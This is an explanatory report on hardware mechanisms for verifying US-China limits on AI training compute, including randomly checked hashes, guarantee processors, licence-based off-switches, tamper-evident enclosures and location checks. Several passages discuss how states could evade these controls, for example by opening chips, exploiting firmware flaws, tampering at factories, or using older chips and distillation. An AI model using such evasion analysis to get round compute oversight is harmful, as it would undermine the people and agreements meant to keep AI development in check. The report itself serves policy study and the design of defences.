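3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must enter the matching data into a secure computer room with no outside connection.
4. Computers in that room analyse the data, for example by repeating part of the work, and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

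The hashes commit the owner to the original data, so it cannot be swapped later, but they reveal nothing useful about it. The taps would be simple and impossible to reprogram. Processors from different suppliers would repeat the important calculations and compare results, so neither government would have to trust the other's chips. Both sides would need to trust only analogue components that inspectors can examine.

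Random checks are enough because a large training run leaves many records. Suppose a forbidden run fills 1,000 intervals, and the verifier checks each interval with a probability of 1%. The chance of missing the run completely is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A run that filled only 50 intervals would go undetected about 60% of the time. The draft assumes a *covert adversary*, a state that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a state is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

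According to the draft, the system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to install. But it requires far more physical security than flexHEG's designers envisage. Guards or cameras would watch everyone who entered the building, and sensors would detect suspicious radio and sound signals. The taps also provide no information about a data centre that the verifier does not know exists.

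False alarms could be just as troublesome, because a hash might fail to match through cheating or through an accident, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If the system made a million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, inspectors would have about one false alarm to investigate every day. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but routinely dismissing mismatches would let a real cheat claim an accident. The draft therefore calls for extensive testing to learn what typical errors look like, and for an agreed series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

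The governments could use a system like this to check compliance with version 8 without enforcing it. The hashes would need reliable dates, so that nobody could pass off work done after 1 March as work done under the old cap. The governments could record the hashes in a witnessed log like the one described for rulesets.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outline a related scheme that uses special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain more limited.

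Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose using verification for a much more ambitious agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training, while everyone keeps access to current, safe applications.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Governments already suspect that foreign chips contain hidden controls. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and demanded an explanation from Nvidia.

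Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors, and argued that they should not have them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that the chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI. Nvidia said a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025).

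CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* recounts that Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government proposed this chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority decrypt them. A year later, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but evade the official access. The chip's designers had missed this flaw, and a missed flaw is also the main danger with an enforced ruleset.

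The objection is strongest against a secret switch that one company or government controls. FlexHEG's supporters want an open design, several signatures and no remote trigger for the tamper response. But a chip that stops when its licence expires still has a built-in way to halt it, and a flaw in the licence check would exist on every chip of that design. Hackers who compromised a reporting-only chip could make it send false reports or leak information, but the chip would have no built-in way to halt a hospital's computers.

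The dispute also shows that a denial can prove little, because outsiders could not inspect the complete design of the H20 and had to take either Nvidia's word or the regulator's. Open firmware and reproducible builds would have let China check the code, but not confirm that the factory made the chip according to the published design. Nvidia later decided to require location tracking from some cloud providers, which differs from a kill switch but is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

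### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar conflict between checking and secrecy. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held material from nuclear weapons without revealing how the weapons were designed. Their solution was an *information barrier*, which let an instrument measure the radiation but display only whether the material met agreed criteria. They never put the system into regular use.

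A guarantee processor that reports only whether a training run stayed under the cap would be an information barrier too, and both sides would have the same worries. The owner must be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspectors must be sure that it doesn't report compliance regardless of what the run did.

One way to reassure both is to build several identical devices and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If a host had rigged two of ten devices and inspectors dismantled five, they would find at least one rigged device 78% of the time. Sampling suits AI chips even better, because a large training run needs thousands of them. If a state had tampered with 10,000 of its 200,000 declared chips, a random sample of 100 would include at least one tampered chip more than 99% of the time. Inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering, and a software attack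 might leave no visible trace.

Simple hardware is also easier to trust. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor with only a few thousand transistors. Its makers had no reason to plant a backdoor to deceive future weapons inspectors, and specialists can examine the whole circuit. Nobody can examine an AI chip's 80 billion transistors this way, which is a good reason to put the trusted part in a separate small processor or a network tap.

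Even good equipment leaves some uncertainty, and governments must decide how much to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than a technical calculation. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

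The same article warns that AI could worsen this conflict. Better analysis would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also let them learn more secrets from the same records. The owner would then want to release less, which would leave more uncertainty for opponents of the agreement to exploit.

It suggests a weaker bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. Each would have some warning of the other's runs. The bargain would need no enforcement on the chips, and an undeclared run would be a breach even if its purpose was good. But a state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

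Technical preparation can also expand the political options. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways to verify missile limits helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) urges researchers to prepare the technical work for AI now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. The nuclear example is not wholly encouraging, however, because New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

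### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and compares them to the voluntary measures the United States and the Soviet Union used to try to avoid accidental conflict.

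In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The clearest statement on verification from Washington came from Trump's adviser David Sacks, who argued that nobody could check whether China kept a promise about AI, whereas the Soviet Union's nuclear promises could be checked. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In the same report, an account linked to Chinese state media wanted the United States to first show that safety rules bind its own AI companies.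 Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, a goal that leaves open how to verify it.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to speed up work on verification between parties that distrust each other. American, Chinese and other researchers followed on 24 November 2026 with *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each can check, and how to develop the equipment so that both sides trust it.

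Sacks's objection is partly technical, and better equipment could resolve some of it, but Trump's is about advantage. After the September summit, he said that the United States led China by at least a year and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with that view joins only if it comes to fear the race more, doubts that its lead will last, or receives something valuable in return.

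## How much of this can be built and relied on today?

If Washington and Beijing agreed on version 8 of the rules tomorrow, they could sign, date and log it with existing software, but they could not buy chips that would apply it. Other industries have used most of the cryptography for years. The parts that measure a training run and stop the chip's owner from interfering with the measurement have mostly been designed but not built.

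| Part | In use today | Still missing for rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Phones, laptops and servers | Chips that count several approvers' signatures |
| Transparency logs | Website certificates, Go packages, Apple's AI servers | A shared log, and chips that insist on proof of logging |
| Attestation | Nvidia's AI chips | Protection against an owner with physical access |
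| Operating licences | Intel's paid-for chip functions | A meter that the owner cannot reset |
| Counting operations | Performance counters on Nvidia's H100 | Tamper-resistant counters, and a joint count across a cluster |
| Sealed enclosures | Small cryptographic modules, such as IBM's | A version that can cool an AI chip |
| Joint control of training runs | Nowhere | A prototype |

### Twenty mechanisms, rated

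The broadest comparison is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester. Ansari reviewed the literature published since 2022, merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, and rated each one on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a bare concept) to 9 (a system in regular use). Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

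| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7 to 9 | Cloud companies' usage records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4 to 6 | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires research and development | 2 to 3 | On-chip metering, flexHEG, off-switches, proof of training |
| Speculative | 1 | Joint cryptographic control of training runs |

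(In a *proof of training*, the developer saves snapshots of a model as it learns, and inspectors repeat parts of the work to check that the snapshots follow from one another.)

Ansari then compared the mechanisms with the needs of national regulators, two-state agreements, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. A national regulator can start with the records cloud companies already keep for billing. A treaty would depend much more on metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches. Ansari concluded that these are the least mature mechanisms, and all of them need years of research.

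The survey's own discussion suggests the gap is narrower than this. It also rates physical inspections, power monitoring, chip registries and controls on chipmaking equipment as well suited to a treaty, and governments could use all of these now or soon. So they could already count chips and inspect buildings, but they can't yet establish how much computing went into a particular model without seeing the developer's secrets.

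The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Ansari acknowledges that secret or commercial projects may be further ahead, and at least one commercial product already is. Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts data while a chip works on it and supports attestation. The survey describes it as limited to single chips, but Nvidia announced a system in January 2026 that extends this protection to 72 AI chips and the links between them, according to VentureBeat. The example's cluster of 20,000 chips would need 278 of these systems, so a proof about a whole training run would still have to combine evidence from all of them.

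Time may be short, because hardware rules are easiest to impose while a few companies make all the advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade by about 2032, or by 2036 on more optimistic assumptions, as chipmaking spreads and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. The survey uses CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the chips to spread. If serious work began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035, which is too late for the pessimistic date and only just in time for the optimistic one.

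### An off-switch that fits on the chip

The off-switch that Petrie published in September 2025 is one of the most detailed designs so far. Each licence-checking circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy roughly 0.5% of an H100. The circuits contain no secret to extract, because the public key is built into the wiring and the private key stays with the licence issuer.

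Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each circuit. Security chips in bank cards need extra circuitry to hide the signals that leak from their calculations and to detect tampering, and Petrie's estimate leaves little room for either. But even if these protections tripled the size of every circuit, 10,000 of them would occupy only 1.5% of the chip. Design work is likely to be a bigger burden than chip area, since engineers would have to fit thousands of circuits into a crowded layout without slowing the chip down, and a mistake in those circuits could stop legitimate work.

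Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of circuit on one chip, so that no single discovery unlocks everything. Some would use secret keys shared with the licensing authority instead of public-key signatures. Others would use no cryptography, only a large store of secret random bits that each licence partly reveals. His main assumed opponent is a secret private project with a billion dollars, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A treaty would need resistance to a hostile state, which he treats as a more ambitious goal.

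Nobody had manufactured this design or flexHEG, or tested either against physical attack, when Ansari's survey appeared.

### Open designs to start from

The guarantee processor could build on existing open designs. Petrie and colleagues name OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible foundations. Both are designs for a *root of trust*, the small circuit that a device relies on first when it starts. It checks the signature on the firmware, protects the device's keys and signs its attestations. Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched OpenTitan, while AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra for data-centre chips.

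A root of trust mainly establishes which software a device is running, whereas a guarantee processor must also track the computations the device performs. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. They would also like it to store months of logs. They estimate that designing an open version that others could build into their chips would take 10 to 40 person-years.

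Even with an open design, the manufactured chips also need to be checked. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing randomly chosen chips with the published design under a microscope. Another option is to run the same instructions on three processors from different makers and accept the answer that at least two of them give. A single rigged processor then couldn't approve a forbidden run or block a permitted one.

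### What became of the 2025 prototypes

The August 2024 memo rated the components between levels 2 and 6 on the readiness scale, and the goal was for all of them to reach at least level 7. The memo also expressed hope for prototypes by the end of 2025.

By April 2025 a flexHEG prototype could measure an AI chip's power consumption in fine detail, as Petrie and Aarne mention. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, and it can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. But the prototype measures power from outside the chip, which is far short of a sealed processor that all the chip's data must pass through. A year later, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI cluster traffic, still listed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among proposed solutions. The published record contains no sign that anyone met the memo's target.

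Funding for this work has been modest. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants from three donors. The largest sums were for two companies, Earendil ($1.34 million for two projects) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million). Another $461,000 was for TamperSec, which develops enclosures. A post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong advertised jobs at TamperSec for engineers to design and prototype them. In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy offers a further $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attempts to break them.

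Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They divide the work into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, the guarantee processor, a reliable record of what a cluster computed, and software that checks the record against the rules. Their estimates for these projects total at least 42 person-years, and more than 90 at the upper end, not including the work of combining the parts.

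The goals have also become less ambitious. In IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, written after the 2025 reports, flexHEG's designers ask for about $30 million over three years to reach level 5 or 6, at which a prototype works in realistic conditions, and would then leave industry to finish the development. The memo's goal was to get further than this in about 16 months.

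The 2025 technical report also aimed for flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them for years afterwards. The report's own forecast barely supported this goal. Petrie and Aarne expected deployment to take two to four years even if the parts proved easy to integrate, so a project that began at once would reach deployment between 2027 and 2029. At the end of 2026, large-scale deployment of sealed chips in 2027 looks unachievable. Simpler measures, such as seals and modified firmware, could arrive sooner.

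### The chips that already exist

A finished design would not change the millions of chips already in data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from leading AI development, counted from the day a manufacturer starts work. The estimate has two parts:

- Adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. This is a rough guess, since chipmakers don't publish their schedules.
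- Once the new chips are on sale, the older generation would remain useful for leading work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to data from the research group Epoch AI.

If manufacturers began in January 2027, the older chips would lose their importance between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

The second part depends on rapid growth. The total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year when Petrie and Aarne wrote. If every new chip from a certain date had a guarantee processor and nobody scrapped an old one, the old chips' share of total computing power would fall to 43% after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, their share after three years would still be 30%.

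A falling share is also a poor measure of what the old chips can do. If E kept 20,000 of them, it could still train a model to version 8's cap in 29 days, however many newer chips the rest of the world had bought. E could then use that model's outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The new chips would count only their own operations, so they would not prevent this unless they also restricted data from outside.

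Retrofitting would close part of this gap. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside engineers to add a guarantee processor. The card sits between an AI chip and the rest of the cluster, data-centre owners can replace it, and modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. But large cloud companies have built their own systems around these cards and would have to cooperate. A card is also easier to bypass than a circuit inside the chip, so the card and chip would need to share an enclosure.

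*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that governments monitor a data centre's cables instead of modifying its chips. Engineers could in principle build the monitoring equipment from off-the-shelf parts, so it could cover existing chips years before chips with flexHEG replaced them. It would cover only declared data centres.

### How strong does the enclosure have to be?

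Researchers have already defeated the physical protection of some attestation systems, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk recounts. An attacker who obtains a device's signing key can make a false report look genuine. Commercial attestation mainly protects customers from a cloud company's software and staff, but attestation used for a treaty would have to withstand a government that owns the building housing the devices and has years to experiment on them.

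Stronger enclosures exist, but for much smaller devices. In April 2025, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, according to Petrie and Aarne. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, but they cannot say what it would cost per device.

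AI chips are harder to enclose because they get so hot. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective wall or carry heat across it. Repairs are also a problem, because any fault inside an enclosure is a reason to open it. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, since it can follow standard server rack dimensions, but it holds more chips that could fail. Suppose each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year. A sealed box of eight chips would then have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a sealed rack of 72 a 98% chance. The rack would need spare chips, or inspectors present at every repair.

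These difficulties are a good argument for *tamper evidence*, which makes interference visible afterwards, rather than trying to make interference impossible. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies would mostly look for software flaws, which ordinary security measures can address. Well-funded criminals could physically attack some chips, but would give up if this cost more than complying. A state could open and alter almost any chip in a specialised laboratory, but doing so thousands of times would be slow and hard to hide. If a team needed a week per chip, 100 teams would take almost four years to convert 20,000. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras to show whether anyone has interfered.

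The equipment is also simpler. An enclosure that only has to show damage probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years and could produce something usable within one to three years. They warn that some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, so they would combine several kinds and pay experts to attack them.

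Evidence of tampering is enough only if somebody inspects the chips and can respond in time, so it suits an agreement under which chips report and governments retaliate against cheating. Chips that must enforce version 8 on an unwilling owner would have to disable themselves before an attacker got through, because a state that has decided to leave the agreement openly will not mind breaking a seal. Hardware for reporting could therefore be ready much sooner than hardware for enforcement.

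Neither kind of enclosure helps if somebody altered the chips before they were sealed. Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from states, since one change at a design office or factory could affect a whole production run and leave every seal intact. Random sampling and inspectors at the factories would help.

### AI that finds flaws and AI that proves their absence

Software attacks are easier to scale than physical ones. AI became much better at finding software flaws during 2026, and its attack on the HAWK signature scheme shows that even specialists' designs are vulnerable. FlexHEG's firmware would be an attractive target because its source code would be public and one flaw could free a country's entire stock of chips from their restrictions.

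The approvers could run the same AI tools on version 8 before signing it and again during the 14-day notice period. This would give defenders a head start with new code, but not with repairs to old code, because AI can turn a published repair into an attack. As AI gets faster at this, the case for sending security fixes encrypted becomes stronger, despite the loss of openness.

*Formal verification* could end part of this contest. It produces a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, that a program meets its written specification for every possible input. The HACMS project, which Dalrymple cites, used this method, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia appears to have already applied it to security code on the small processors that manage its AI chips. Formal verification has been too laborious for most software, but AI is reducing the work required. The machine-checked proofs that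 accompanied Anthropic's November result on lattices show that AI systems that find weaknesses can also write proofs.

Proofs help defenders most where the code is short and its purpose is exact, such as "accept an update only if four listed approvers signed this record" or "never install a lower version number". The approvers could insist on proofs for the signature check, the version counter and the licence meter before manufacture, especially as some of this code may be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite.

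The rest of the ruleset is less promising. Nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous training run, so the workload checker can't be proved correct against a complete specification, and developers will keep changing the workloads. AI could search the checker for gaps indefinitely. A proof about software also assumes that the processor executes each instruction correctly, which a physical attack can prevent. AI is therefore likely to make it easier to establish reliably who signed an update, while checks on whether a cluster stayed within the rules remain open to attack.

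### Location checks are arriving first

Petrie and colleagues expected flexHEG to grow out of security features that companies and the US government already wanted. Companies would demand better protection for their models, export controls would require security features on chips sold abroad, and governments would later adapt the same hardware to international agreements. This plan lost one of its supports in May 2025, when the new US administration scrapped a framework issued that January that would have imposed security conditions on many foreign data centres.

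What has advanced is location checking. The best-studied method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres.

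If the server were in Singapore, a reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless somebody has extracted its key. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. The H100 already has the secure hardware to sign the replies.

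Chip tracking began as a research idea, but Nvidia has decided to make its own tracking technology a condition of doing business with some foreign cloud providers. The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

Location checks would give governments practice with several things that compute rules also need, including a separate key for every chip, regular attestation and a record of where chips are supposed to be. They would not measure training or apply a cap, so a chip in an approved building in Malaysia could exceed 10^26 operations and still pass the check.

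They also depend on the authority of one government. Congress would set the requirement, the US Commerce Department would administer it, and an American company would write and sign the software. No other country would have a vote, and after the dispute over the H20, China has little reason to see this arrangement as neutral. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that early systems would not be entirely trustworthy to other countries, whose experts could not have watched the chips being made. They suggest that the manufacturer could later share its designs and let those experts take sample chips apart.

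Handing over control would be harder than sharing designs. Nvidia builds the keys that anchor an H100's security into the chip during manufacture. The company could add software that requires four of five governments to approve a new rule, but it could also remove that software with another update that only Nvidia had signed. A real quorum would need chips that recognise the approvers' keys from the start and reject any update signed only by the manufacturer.
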